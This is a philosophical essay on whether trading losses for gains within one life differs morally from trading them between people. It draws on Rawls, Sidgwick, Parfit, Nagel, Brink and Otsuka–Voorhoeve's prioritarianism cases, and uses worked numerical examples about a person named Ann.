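Rawls began with the whole life, adapting from the American philosopher Josiah Royce the idea that a person is a human life lived according to a plan. He held that the plan that is rational for a person determines that person's good. A plan is rational if it is consistent with the principles of rational choice, applied to all the relevant features of the person's situation, and if it is the one, among the plans that meet this condition, that the person would choose with "deliberative rationality", with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences.

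Rawls illustrated three principles of rational choice with the choice between a holiday in Paris and one in Rome. If you have a definite aim, you should choose the best means to it. If you can do everything in Paris that you wanted to do in Rome, and something else as well, you should go to Paris. You should also go to Paris if both cities offer roughly the same things, but some of your aims are more likely to succeed there and none is less likely to. Rawls called these the principles of effective means, inclusiveness and greater likelihood. He also called them counting principles, because to apply them you more or less count the aims that each plan would achieve, without asking how much you want each one.

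This makes them fairly uncontroversial, but they often settle nothing. Dancing and teaching would each give Ann things the other can't, so neither career includes the other. The second condition then applies. Ann's good is whichever of the remaining plans she would choose if she knew all the facts and had properly imagined what it would be like to carry out each one. Rawls took this idea from Sidgwick, who had found the definition admissible but had not finally preferred it. The definition doesn't itself require equal concern for all times, which Rawls listed separately among the principles for choosing plans.

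Rawls considered a more general rule, that Ann should choose the plan with the largest expected balance of satisfaction. He didn't call it false, but he called it a formal principle that only *seems* to give a general answer, because it provides no procedure for making up one's mind. Ann still has to decide what she most wants and how important each of her aims is relative to the others. If she decides that dancing matters most to her, we can say afterwards that it offers her the most satisfaction, but she won't have found this out by calculating it beforehand.

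Rawls observed that in choosing a profession we also partly choose what we will want later. Years of dancing or teaching will give Ann interests she doesn't have now, so we can't take her desires as fixed and ask which career would satisfy more of them. Rawls thought she had some reason to prefer the plan that develops the wider range of interests, provided she is equally likely to fulfil them. Someone might object that people don't miss what they have never learned to want. Part of Rawls's answer was the Aristotelian Principle, a claim about human motivation. It holds that people enjoy exercising their developed abilities, and enjoy it more the more complex those abilities are.

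Rawls was quite relaxed about how much people should deliberate over their plans. A plan becomes less specific for later periods, and the details can wait until one knows more. One of his principles is to keep our options open when we aren't sure which we will want. It is also rational to settle for a satisfactory plan when looking for a better one would be more trouble than it is worth. People lack full information, but if they do the best that a rational person could with what they know, their plan is subjectively rational, even if they would have chosen another had they known more.

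### Continuity, order and responsibility to self

Two further principles apply to how a plan runs through time, and neither fits easily with treating a life as a sum of separate periods. According to the principle of continuity, a plan should have a certain unity, with something like a dominant theme. Earlier and later activities affect each other, and Rawls thought we should presumably avoid large swings up and down. He denied that there is a "separate utility function for each period", so on his view we can't generally work out how good a life is by valuing each period separately and adding the results.

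He also thought that, other things equal, people should prefer rising expectations, or at least ones that don't fall significantly. This preference ranks (4, 5) above (5, 4), but it is compatible with temporal neutrality because Rawls didn't favour late benefits for being late. One of his explanations was that the pleasures of anticipation are stronger than those of memory. A believer in adding can accept this and include the pleasure of looking forward in the earlier period's score. Rawls also thought that later activities can often bring together the results and enjoyments of a whole life in a way that the activities of a declining life can't. This explanation is harder for a believer in adding to accommodate because, if it is right, the value of the second period depends on what came before it. Brink allows for views on which the shape of a life contributes to its value. He says that someone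 with equal concern for every part of her life can still place the goods later if that makes the life as a whole better.

The most important of these ideas for the comparison with society is what Rawls called responsibility to self. He said a rational person should always act so that she never needs to blame herself, however things turn out. If Ann takes a risk that ends badly, she may be very sorry, but she should be able to look back and say that the balance of reasons required her choice, or at least permitted it, given what she could know. Rawls thought we would be surprised by someone who cared no more about how she would later view her present actions than about the affairs of strangers.

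Rawls added that this principle "resembles a principle of right", the kind of principle that settles claims between different people. A person should adjust the claims of the self at different times so that the self at each time can affirm the plan that the person has followed and is still following. The person at one time, "so to speak", must have no ground for complaint about what the person did at another. Ann may willingly endure hardship for a later benefit, but it has to be acceptable to her at the time, given the good she expects or has already achieved.

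Under this test, if Ann is injured at thirty-five but still thinks her years on the stage were worth it, she can affirm the plan that gave her (9, 1), and her worst period gives her no grounds for complaint. If she danced on against medical advice, with no thought for how she would live afterwards, she may well have grounds for complaint. The test therefore depends on what Ann could reasonably think of her own conduct. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, it is neither a rule of adding nor a rule of protecting the worst period.

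But the test doesn't exclude maximizing either. Someone who believes that a rational person always seeks the largest total can say that Ann never has a complaint if she has followed the plan that provides it, since the balance of reasons required that plan. Rawls's principle requires that Ann be able to justify her choices to herself at every age, but whether the largest total would always justify them depends on what her reasons are. Rawls also qualified the resemblance to a principle of right with "so to speak". Ann at twenty and Ann at fifty don't negotiate, and he described the person who follows the principle as seeing herself as one continuing being over time.

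### Goods that nobody planned

In "The Idea of a Life Plan", an essay in *The Autonomy of Morality*, Charles Larmore rejects the view that a good life is one lived according to a rational plan. He traces this view back to ancient philosophy and includes Rawls among its modern defenders. He calls the idea that life should be the object of a plan "false to the human condition". He argues that the happiness we find in life is more often a good that befalls us unexpectedly than one we had reason to pursue, and he thinks Marcel Proust understood this better than the philosophers did.

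Larmore's objections to life plans concern value. According to Joe Mintoff (2009), who defends such plans, Larmore mentions the familiar complaint that plans go wrong because the world is unpredictable, but answers it himself, since a person can choose aims that luck can't easily spoil. He argues instead that any idea we have formed of our good comes from past experience, so it is bound to leave out kinds of good we have not yet experienced. For example, people may understand the happiness of having children only after the time for choosing it. He also thinks that being surprised by such a good is itself part of what makes life worth living, and nobody can plan to be surprised by a particular thing.

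Rawls had already answered one form of this objection. He defines a person's good by what the person would choose under ideal conditions, and this hypothetical criterion doesn't tell anyone to go through life planning and calculating. Rawls even said that an individual, or a whole society, might conceivably achieve happiness moved entirely by spontaneous inclination. With enough luck, people could happen to live as they would have chosen after full deliberation. But we would still need a conception of their good to tell whether they had been lucky, since they might be deluded about it.

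That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Rawls's rational person needs a timetable for the next forty years. It also weakens some proposed alternatives. *A fresh approach to life plans* (2016), a post on the blog Understanding Society, argues that a life is more a series of projects, accidents and contingencies than a planned painting or building, and that people need a "framework of navigation" with some general values and purposes. But a set of general aims, with the details left open until the time comes, is close to what Rawls meant by a plan. Steinfath (2023), in *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*, criticizes the idea that we can rationally plan and form the future in light of our ends. Rawls's criterion doesn't require that much control over the future, although his advice about choosing plans assumes some.

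Mintoff goes further and defends planning as a practice. He concedes that people can live well without a plan, like an easy-going man who drifts into a suitable job and a happy marriage, but he thinks it unwise to count on such luck. He argues that a sensible plan can accommodate surprises because it is open to revision. Someone who discovers philosophy or falls in love can still reconsider what she is doing with her life. He also doubts that surprise is worth as much as Larmore believes. The delight of discovering a good matters less than the good itself, so it would usually have been better to know about it sooner. Late discoveries can also be painful, because there may no longer be time to enjoy them in any depth.

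These replies deal fairly well with the value of surprise. A fully informed Ann could choose a plan under which the actual Ann would come upon some good unexpectedly. Larmore's other objection is more serious, because it affects the criterion itself. Rawls said that we choose between future desires in the light of our present ones. Suppose Ann has never wanted children but, if she had them, would find them the best thing in her life. If full information includes a vivid sense of what that would be like, perhaps she would choose now to have them. But perhaps no amount of imagination would make her care about having children until she had become a different sort of person. In that case the plan she would choose today leaves out something that she would later regard as her greatest good. Rawls could say that having children isn't part of her good as things stand, but that is hard to reconcile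 with his view that the self at each time should be able to affirm the plan.

Larmore's criticism challenges the idea that a choice Ann could make now, however well informed, fixes the value of everything that will happen to her. Temporal neutrality is a less ambitious idea, and the criticism doesn't affect it. A good that surprises Ann at sixty still counts just as much as one that surprises her at thirty, and Sidgwick, as a hedonist, could count the pleasure whenever it came.

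### Pleasure as a single aim

A hedonist can avoid the difficulties of comparing dancing with teaching in a different way. If all Ann's aims are means to one further end, she can ask how far each career would serve it. Rawls called such an end a dominant end, and he understood why people want one. It seems to give a person a method she can follow for herself in every choice and that leads to the best result, at least when she has good information and can do the calculation.

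Rawls thought happiness can't play this role, because being happy largely consists in successfully carrying out a rational plan, so one needs the plan first. Power and wealth are more definite, but he thought it inhuman to pursue either without ever limiting the pursuit for the sake of something else. He used Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, to show how extreme such a view is when someone holds it consistently. Loyola held that our sole end is to serve God and thereby save our souls, and he accepted that we should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only so far as this serves that end.

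Rawls argued that pleasure only seems a less fanatical goal because people take pleasure in all sorts of things. If pleasure is a particular quality of feeling, definite enough to measure, then caring about it above everything else is as unbalanced as caring only about power. If it isn't, it can't serve as the measure that the hedonist needs. He accused Sidgwick of moving between these two views of pleasure. Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends as desirable, and denied that it was a separate measurable quality, but Rawls thought he relied on such a quality later, when he used pleasure to weigh knowledge, beauty and friendship against one another.

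Sidgwick could answer with his assumption that people can tell, while having an experience, how desirable it is as a feeling. Such judgments might form a scale even if pleasures have no single sensation in common. But the scale would then depend on how the person compares quite different experiences, such as a short, intense pleasure and a long, mild one, and Rawls thought that this brings back the original problem. Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain. Someone who agrees with him has adopted a standard for comparing pleasure with pain that is more basic than either, and Rawls concluded that the person herself must decide how to compare them.

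He gave a similar answer to economists. He said that a utility function representing Ann's preferences describes only the outcome of her deliberation, not how she should deliberate. It needn't be a sum over periods either. If she prefers the life of (4, 5) to the life of (9, 1), we can give the first a higher utility, although its total is lower. So accepting that rational people always maximize *something* doesn't commit anyone to saying that they maximize the sum of their welfare at different times.

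Rawls summed up his objection by saying, "Human good is heterogeneous because the aims of the self are heterogeneous." He admitted that putting everything in the service of one end doesn't strictly violate the counting principles, but he said it strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad. He was appealing to our judgments about what matters in a life, and a convinced hedonist may not share them.

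### Which premise Rawls accepted

Rawls's own view of one life is therefore more complicated than the one in his passage on utilitarianism, where well-being is built up from satisfactions at different moments. He later wrote that the importance we assign to different parts of our life should depend on the whole plan, as far as we can determine it. A person who follows such a plan may still accept losses for the sake of later gains, but she needn't aim for the largest sum of satisfactions.

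Rawls may have believed both things without noticing the difference. But when he describes how satisfactions make up a life, he is explaining how someone might be led to utilitarianism, and he need not agree with every step. Brink says that Rawls and other critics of utilitarianism accept balancing within a life "at least for the sake of argument", which seems about right for this part of the passage. Near the end of the book, Rawls connects two views he rejects, one about a single person and the other about society. He says that if a person can order her life only by maximizing pleasure, it is natural to think that a group should order its collective actions by maximizing the group's pleasure. The hedonist seeks pleasure as pleasure and not as *his* pleasure, so it makes little difference to the method whose pleasure it is.

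Rawls does appear to speak for himself in some of the passage. He says that a person "quite properly" advances their rational ends as far as possible, at least when others are not affected. Nothing in his later account contradicts this, since a person can advance their rational ends by carrying out a rational plan as fully as they can. His argument that people and societies need different principles also suggests that he thought there was *some* correct principle for a single person. The most plausible reading is that he accepted that people are free to make sacrifices for their own later good and to pursue their rational ends, but only granted the utilitarian the claim that a life's value is the sum of its moments.

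This doesn't damage his objection to the extension argument. If adding is the right principle for one person, he can still say that we shouldn't expect it to suit many, and if it is wrong even for one person, the argument starts from a false premise. But it does mean that Rawls doesn't support the first half of the claim that a larger sum is always enough to justify a loss within a life and never enough between lives. On his account, Ann may go to the dentist partly because 5 is more than 3, but also because she can see the bad afternoon and the year without toothache as parts of one plan, which she can affirm both today and next year. When the 5 go to Ben, his good year belongs to his plan, and Ann may have no reason to affirm a plan of her own that contains only the loss.

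## Why balancing within one life seemed innocent

Rawls's rational person can accept a bad afternoon at the dentist because she sees it and the following year as parts of one life. But this only works if she already cares about the following year. Sidgwick noticed that philosophers rarely ask people to justify concern for their own future, although they regularly ask them to justify concern for others.

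### Sidgwick's question to the egoist

In his chapter on the proof of utilitarianism, Sidgwick observed that people want a proof that they should aim at everyone's happiness, but not that they should aim at their own. He couldn't see a reason for this difference as a matter of abstract philosophy. An egoist, who thinks it rational for each person to pursue their own greatest good, asks why he should give up his happiness for the greater happiness of another. Sidgwick replied that one can similarly ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure now for a larger one later. If Ann may ask why Ben's 5 units should matter to her, she may also ask why her own 5 units next year should matter to her today.

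Sidgwick admitted that this question seems paradoxical from the standpoint of common sense. But he thought that the followers of David Hume, at least, couldn't dismiss it as absurd, because they denied that a permanent self underlies a person's experiences. If Ann is only a connected series of feelings, it isn't obvious why one part of the series should be more concerned with a later part than with the series that makes up Ben. Sidgwick then let the difficulty drop, saying that as a matter of common sense it isn't worthwhile to give people reasons for pursuing their own interest, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

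Sidgwick came closest to an answer eighty pages later, in his concluding chapter. He wrote that it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us is therefore concerned with the quality of our own existence in a way that we are not concerned with anyone else's. He did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction isn't fundamental in deciding what it is ultimately rational for an individual to aim at.

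So Sidgwick, a utilitarian, had insisted on the separateness of persons decades before Rawls. He concluded from it that nobody can prove Ann irrational if she refuses to lose 3 so that Ben can gain 5, but not that a society would be wrong to make the trade. He was no more certain that it is reasonable to aim at the general happiness than that it is reasonable to aim at one's own, and he called the unresolved conflict between these aims the "Dualism of the Practical Reason".

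It is unclear how the fact that people are distinct supports even Sidgwick's limited conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of egoism sets out several readings. On the most natural one, Sidgwick was pointing to ordinary facts, such as that Ann has her own history and memories. Utilitarians accept those facts too, so they can ask why the facts imply anything about what Ann should aim at. He may instead have been rejecting theories that deny there are separate individuals, such as Schopenhauer's view that each self is really identical with all the others. But showing that Ann and Ben are two people doesn't show that it matters which of them benefits. Or perhaps he thought that a person's own point of view is no more arbitrary than a completely impartial one. But then it is hard to see why he thought the points of view in between, such as that of a family or a country,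 are arbitrary.

The passage might explain why Ann may limit her concern to her own life, but it doesn't obviously explain why she should care about all of that life. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) suggests an answer when he says that the distinction between lives is deep if the unity of each life is deep. On this reading, Sidgwick's two challenges both depend on what a person is, and they can't both succeed. An egoist who challenges benevolence relies on the common-sense view that people are deeply distinct, while someone who challenges prudence relies on Hume's view. Sidgwick accepted the common-sense view and thought Hume was wrong, so it isn't surprising that he never developed the challenge to prudence.

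### Persons and times

One can also compare persons with times without relying on any theory of the self. Nagel used the comparison to defend concern for others in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). The book first gives an account of prudence, then models its case for altruism on that account.

Next year Ann will have a reason to want to be free of toothache. Nagel thought that this is already a reason for her today. If reasons had force only when they arose, she would have no reason to prepare now, and no reason later to regret having ignored the future. Nagel thought that anyone who lived like this would be cut off from her own future, because she would fail to see the present as just one time among others. He then argued that a person who sees no reason to act in someone else's interests makes a similar mistake, because she fails to see herself as just one person among others.

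If Nagel was right, Ben's 5 units give Ann a reason too. But it doesn't follow that the reason is strong enough to justify her loss, or that anyone should decide by subtracting 3 from 5. Nagel himself resisted that step, and in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink includes him with Rawls, Nozick and Bernard Williams among the critics who reject utilitarian balancing between people. Brink thinks this is awkward for Nagel, because if persons and times must have the same structure, and we maximize over the times in a life, it seems we must maximize over persons as well. Nagel could avoid this by loosening the parallel, or by denying that we should simply maximize within a life. Das (2003) notes in *Prudence, Identity, and Value* that Nagel later abandoned the claim that acceptable reasons must be the same for everyone, which was the part of his theory that supported altruism.

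Parfit used the comparison between persons and times to attack the self-interest theory, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever will be best for them over their life as a whole. He called it a hybrid, because it lets Ann favour herself over other people but doesn't let her favour the present over other times. Its two main rivals are more uniform:

| Theory | May Ann favour herself? | May Ann favour the present? |
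|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick's rational benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

According to the present-aim theory, what a person has most reason to do depends on what she wants or values when she acts. Its defenders can point out that "I" picks out one person in much the same way that "now" picks out one time. We often think about the two in similar ways. Someone may know that an awful job has to be done and wish somebody else were doing it, just as she may know that her tooth has to be drilled and wish it weren't happening now.

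On the self-interest theory, it matters who gets the 5 units but not when they come, so critics can attack it from both sides. A utilitarian will ask why the recipient should matter if the timing doesn't, and a present-aim theorist will ask why the timing shouldn't matter as well. An argument that defeats one critic may help the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the obvious reason for an egoist to ignore timing is that only the amount of good matters. But that would also be a reason to ignore whose good it is, and the egoist would then have to give up egoism.

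Parfit suspected that Sidgwick missed the strength of this attack because he was a hedonist. If pleasure is the only good, the counterpart of egoism for a single moment seems to be the rule that Ann should make her present state of mind as pleasant as possible. Parfit imagined a person in agony who can either endure one more minute, after which the agony will end for ever, or press a button that stops it immediately but soon brings it back for fifty years. Under this rule the person should press the button, which is absurd. The present-aim theory doesn't have this consequence, since people can care *now* about the next fifty years. Parfit even allowed a version that rationally requires people to care equally about all parts of their lives, though this concern need not outweigh all their other concerns.

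The hybrid charge shows that "5 is more than 3" can't be Ann's whole reason for going to the dentist if she wants to deny that it is also a sufficient reason for the trade with Ben. It doesn't show that she should skip the dentist. Sidgwick made a related point about egoists. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, one can reply that another person's equal happiness must be just as good. That reply isn't available if he says only that he ought to pursue *his own* happiness. A defender of Rawls's contrast likewise needs a reason that mentions Ann, and the most obvious one is that the 5 units will be hers.

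### The answer from compensation

Brink develops Nozick's remarks about the dentist into a general argument. Temporal neutrality requires sacrifices, and we should be able to justify the sacrifices we demand. When Ann gives up something now for a greater good later, her sacrifice is justified because she is both the benefactor and the beneficiary, so compensation is "automatic". When the benefit goes to Ben, she is not compensated unless he reciprocates in some way. Brink says this leads critics of utilitarianism to look for separate principles of distribution between people, which would have to be acceptable to each person affected.

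This also gives the egoist an answer to the hybrid charge. She can base her two seemingly unrelated rules on the principle that a sacrifice needs compensation, together with the fact that Ann and Ben are different people. The principle supports indifference to when Ann receives a benefit, since she receives it either way, but not to whether she or Ben receives it.

The appeal to compensation is a better answer to the utilitarian than to someone who doubts that she should care about her future. A promise of repayment next year will reassure Ann only if she already regards next year's benefit as repayment to *her*. If she doubts this, telling her that the same person will receive the benefit just repeats the claim she was questioning. Brink answers that the proper subjects of compensation are whole persons, not shorter-lived parts of them. His argument therefore depends on a view about the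 unity of a life and can't replace one.

Calling compensation within one life "automatic" can also mislead. If the 5 units come next year, they will go to Ann, but they may not come. And people can compensate one another. Suppose that Ben, having gained his 5, does Ann a favour that is worth 4 to her and costs him 4. Both end up 1 unit ahead, and Ben has more than made up Ann's loss. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick similarly allows that you aren't using a trading partner solely as a means, even if he dislikes what you intend to do with his goods, as long as he knows your plans and still gains enough to be willing to trade. So compensation does not separate trades within a life from trades between lives as neatly as the usual examples suggest.

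Nozick also appeals to more than compensation. He starts from costs that each of us sometimes *chooses* to bear. He objects that a person sacrificed for others has only one life and gets no "overbalancing good" in return. He adds that "no one is entitled to force this upon him", least of all a state, which must be neutral between its citizens. Choice, a single life, repayment, and the position of one citizen relative to another each suggest a different explanation of why it is fine to accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, as we do when we go to the dentist.

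### Four explanations

The explanation from compensation is that Ann later receives a benefit that more than makes up for her loss. Brink emphasizes this explanation, which in its simplest form requires only that Ann receive the benefit and that it be larger than her loss.

One might say instead that the trade is innocent because Ann chose to bear the loss, whether or not it turned out to be worthwhile. We can call this explanation authorship. It fits Rawls's wording well, since the people in his innocent case impose the sacrifice on themselves.

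On the explanation from unity, we are evaluating a whole life, and both the bad afternoon and the better year belong to it. This is easy to confuse with compensation. If the value of a life is the sum of the welfare in its periods, the two explanations always give the same result, because Ann's total rises exactly when she gains more than she loses. They can give different results if the value of a life also depends on how its parts fit together. Suppose Ann gives up 3 units of welfare when she is young and gains only 2 when she is old. The gain doesn't fully compensate her for the loss. But if lives that improve are better than lives that decline, as some philosophers think, the exchange could still make her life as a whole better.

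The reverse can also happen. Imagine Ann abandons a half-written book, the thing she most wanted to do with her life, for a job that makes her later years more comfortable. She may be better off period by period, yet she could reasonably think that her life has gone worse. Brink says that many of our aims are to live a certain sort of life or to be a certain sort of person, and that we should judge their success from the perspective of the whole life. That perspective is controversial, since Parfit (1982) argues in *Personal Identity and Rationality* that a person may rationally care less about parts of her future to which she has weaker psychological connections.

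Finally, one might say that the trade is innocent because it involves no competing claims. Nobody else wants the 3 units Ann gives up or objects to her gaining 5, so there is no dispute for a principle of justice to settle. This explains why Rawls first considers a person whose choices affect nobody else. It also explains why critics of utilitarianism ask for principles that each affected person could accept, which would be a strange request if only one person were affected.

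### Varying the trade

In the usual example, Ann makes her own dental appointment and is better off next year. Her gain compensates her for the loss, she chose the loss, the loss and the gain fall within one life, and nobody else has a competing claim. In the usual contrasting example, someone takes 3 units from Ann to give Ben 5, and none of these four things is true. Most people approve of the dental appointment and object to the trade with Ben, but any of the four differences could explain their judgments equally well. To find out what makes the difference, we have to compare cases that differ in fewer ways.

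When Ann's brother cancels her holiday to pay into her pension, she still gains more than she loses within a single life, and nobody else has a claim to the money. The only difference from her doing it herself is that she didn't choose the trade. Anyone who thinks that her brother has wronged her, or even that he owes her a justification, must therefore think that it matters who makes the choice, at least if the numbers include everything that affects her welfare.

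Now suppose that Ann chooses the dentist, has the bad afternoon, and dies in an accident before she can enjoy the better year. She has lost 3 and gained nothing. Neither compensation nor unity can justify the loss by its results, because her life contains only the bad part of the trade. But it would be odd to say that she made a foolish choice. If *p* was her chance of living to receive the benefit, the expected value of going was

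5*p* − 3,

which is positive whenever *p* is greater than 0.6. A healthy person planning for next year can usually count on much better odds than that.

Brink can explain this with a distinction he takes from Sidgwick. Objective reasons depend on the facts, and subjective reasons depend on what the person believes or could reasonably believe. Given the accident, going to the dentist did Ann no good, but she still had a strong subjective reason to go. Brink thinks that prudence is primarily a theory of objective reasons, but that we should usually base praise and blame on subjective ones, so he need not blame Ann for imprudence. However, the explanation has changed from compensation to the *prospect* of compensation. If we still find nothing wrong with Ann's choice when she never got the benefit, then actual compensation can't be what made it innocent.

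The case in which Ann agrees to lose 3 so that Ben can gain 5 is a harder case for the appeal to compensation, because she doesn't even expect to get anything back. Imagine that she undergoes an unpleasant procedure to donate bone marrow to him. She may get some satisfaction from having helped. Sidgwick warned that an onlooker often can't tell how far such sympathetic and moral pleasure compensates a person for a sacrifice, but here the 3 units are what Ann loses *after* we have counted any such pleasure, so her sacrifice is real.

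Parfit describes a more extreme case, in which he chooses a painful death to save several other people. He adds that if he had refused, he would have felt no remorse and the rest of his life would have been well worth living, so he isn't secretly doing what is best for himself. He argues that the choice can still be rational, because he cares even more about the other people's survival than about his own. A strict believer in the self-interest theory has to call it irrational. But even she needn't say that anyone has treated him unjustly, since he chose the sacrifice himself.

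Bone marrow donation also complicates the explanation from competing claims. Ben needs the marrow and Ann has a claim not to have the procedure, so there is a possible conflict between them, which Ann removes by giving up her claim. If this makes the trade innocent, the explanation is her authorship of the decision.

The table puts the cases together. Each explanation counts a trade as innocent where the answer to its question is yes.

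| Trade | Compensation: does Ann get back more than she loses? | Authorship: does Ann choose the loss? | Unity: does one life contain both the loss and the gain? | No competing claims: is the trade free of conflict with anyone else's claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses the dentist and gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ann's brother forces the trade on her and she gains | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
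| Ann chooses the dentist but dies before the gain | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ann agrees to lose so that Ben gains | No | Yes | No | Yes, once she gives up her claim |
| Someone forces Ann to lose so that Ben gains | No | No | No | No |

The answers under authorship come closest to ordinary judgments. Most people are uneasy when someone forces a trade on Ann, but see nothing unjust in the trades she chooses. This might suggest that choice explains why balancing within one life seemed innocent, and that the difference between one life and two mattered only because people usually choose their own sacrifices and rarely choose the ones others impose on them.

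But authorship explains too little. Suppose that Ann knowingly gives up 5 units next year to get 3 today. The choice is hers and she wrongs nobody, but it doesn't seem sensible for her welfare. An "innocent" trade can mean one that makes sense for the person who bears the loss, or one in which nobody treats that person unjustly. Compensation and unity mainly help explain whether the trade makes sense for Ann, while authorship helps explain whether she has a complaint against somebody else. The dentist trade passes both tests, so it is easy to treat them as one. The tests give different results once another person acts for Ann's good, and the four explanations then have different implications for what that person may do.

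The absence of competing claims isn't enough for either kind of innocence. If someone broke Ann's finger for no reason, nobody else's claim would compete with hers, but the act would be neither good for her nor fair to her. A defender of this explanation could reply that it was only meant to show why we don't need a principle for settling disputes between people. That is reasonable, but something else, presumably compensation or unity, must then explain why Ann's loss is worth bearing.

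There is also some evidence that the contrast between one life and two doesn't depend on choice. Suppose a storm ruins Ann's holiday and she loses 3 units, but because she is at home she meets someone whose friendship brings her 5 over the following year. Nobody chose this trade, and nobody has wronged her. Looking back, she can say that the storm was good for her on the whole. Now suppose instead that the storm ruins Ann's holiday and saves Ben's crops, so that she loses 3 and he gains 5. Again nobody chose the trade or wronged anyone. Ben can say that the storm was good for him, but Ann can't say that it was good for her, and no third person had both the ruined holiday and the good harvest. A utilitarian will answer that the storm was still good on the whole, even if it would be tactless to tell Ann so.

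## Testing the contrast with equal benefits

The storm that ruined Ann's holiday and saved Ben's crops did more good than harm, so a utilitarian can easily answer anyone who regrets it. That answer isn't available when we compare two possible benefits of the same size. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer either one, whoever would receive it. So if we are indifferent when Ann would receive either one, but not when one would go to Ann and the other to Ben, we must think it matters whether the benefits would go to the same person or to different people.

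A well-known test of this kind comes from Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). As Porter recounts it in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012), a person we can call Ann has an even chance of developing a very severe impairment or a slight one. The first would leave her unable even to sit up for much of the time, while the second would only limit how far she could walk without difficulty. She can have one of two treatments, but must have it before anyone knows which impairment is coming. One treatment helps only if the impairment is very severe, and would let her sit up, though she would still need other people's help to move about. The other helps only if the impairment is slight, and would restore her to full health.

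Ann is indifferent between the treatments. Otsuka and Voorhoeve imagine a stranger who wants to act morally and must choose for her, ignoring for now how well off anyone else is. They think the stranger could reasonably be indifferent too. Then they replace Ann with a group who share her preferences. Half of them will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one, and the stranger must choose one treatment to give everyone. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should now choose the treatment for the very severe impairment, and respondents in surveys they cite agreed.

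The treatments and their possible benefits are the same in both cases. But if Ann receives the treatment for the slight impairment and then develops the very severe one, the stranger can tell her that the treatment gave her a chance of full health, which she valued just as highly as the help she missed. The stranger can't say this to the people in the group who develop the very severe impairment, because the treatment for the slight impairment could only have helped others, who were going to be better off anyway.

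### What makes the benefits equal

Otsuka and Voorhoeve explain their measure of welfare in *Equality versus Priority*, a later essay. One option has higher expected welfare for a person if and only if she would prefer it after calm, well-informed deliberation about her own interests alone. If she would be indifferent, the two options have equal expected welfare. This measure rules out the objection that the benefits aren't equal because being able to sit up seems worth more than being able to walk a few extra miles. If it were worth more, even a utilitarian would give the group the treatment for the very severe impairment.

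For example, suppose Ann's welfare is 0.2 with the very severe impairment, 0.4 if treatment makes that impairment less severe, 0.8 with the slight impairment, and 1 in full health. The two possible results are equally likely, so her expected welfare is their average.

| | If the impairment is very severe | If the impairment is slight | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for the very severe impairment | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
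| Treatment for the slight impairment | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These numbers already reflect Ann's attitude to risk. If she dreaded the very severe impairment more, she would prefer the treatment for it, and the numbers would be different. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, quote Otsuka and Voorhoeve as saying that, according to surveys, people who imagine themselves in this predicament would typically be indifferent, like Ann.

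### The trouble for prioritarians

Prioritarians can easily explain the judgment about the group. They believe that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is, so they rank outcomes by the sum

*G* = Σᵢ *g*(*wᵢ*),

where *wᵢ* is the welfare of person *i*. The function *g* is always rising but strictly concave, which means that each extra unit of welfare adds less than the one before. By "worse off" prioritarians mean at a lower absolute level, not lower than somebody else. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

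If *g* is the square root, moving someone from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.185 to the sum, while moving someone from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.106. The stranger should therefore give the group the treatment for the very severe impairment. The figures are the same when both possible futures are Ann's. The standard way of applying the view to risk is to work out the moral value of each possible result and then take the average. The treatment for the very severe impairment has an even chance of adding 0.185, which is worth 0.093, and the other treatment is worth 0.053. So the stranger has to choose the treatment for the very severe impairment even when only Ann is involved and she has no preference.

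Sometimes the stranger would even have to choose against Ann's preference. Suppose the slight impairment is a little worse, at 0.7. Curing it would now raise her welfare by 0.3, compared with 0.2 from the other treatment, and Ann would want the cure if she were thinking only of her own good. But the move from 0.7 to 1 adds only 0.163 to the prioritarian sum, less than the 0.185 from the other treatment. With this choice of *g*, a prioritarian stranger should choose the cure only if it would raise Ann's welfare by more than about 0.34.

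Otsuka and Voorhoeve find it odd to decide what to do for one person by a standard other than what is good for her. They think prioritarians make the opposite mistake to the one Rawls attributed to utilitarians, by applying to one person a principle that suits a society of people with conflicting interests.

### Keeping two people in both cases

Replacing one person with a group changes the number of people as well as who might benefit. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey remove this difference with another pair of cases. Albert and Bob are ten-year-old boys with a considerable visual impairment, which puts each of them at 0.8 on a scale where excellent vision is 1. In both cases, an unpredictable change in sight will occur unless a stranger intervenes. In the first, it can affect only Albert, who has an even chance of gaining full sight or losing some of the sight he has. In the second, Albert still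 faces the possible loss, but the possible gain is Bob's. The figures below assume a loss of 0.1.

| | If there is a gain | If there is a loss | Albert's expected welfare | Bob's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert faces both the gain and the loss | Albert 1, Bob 0.8 | Albert 0.7, Bob 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bob may gain, Albert may lose | Albert 0.8, Bob 1 | Albert 0.7, Bob 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
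| The stranger intervenes | Both 0.8 | Both 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey claim that for some size of loss, the stranger may choose not to intervene when Albert faces both the gain and the loss, but should intervene when the gain would be Bob's. They needn't say that 0.1 is the right size, or that it is always permissible to do what maximizes Albert's expected welfare. Their reason is that if Albert faced both and was unlucky, the stranger could tell him afterwards that the risk was taken for his sake. But if only Bob could have gained, the stranger took the risk for Bob's sake, and Albert was going to end up worse off than Bob whatever happened.

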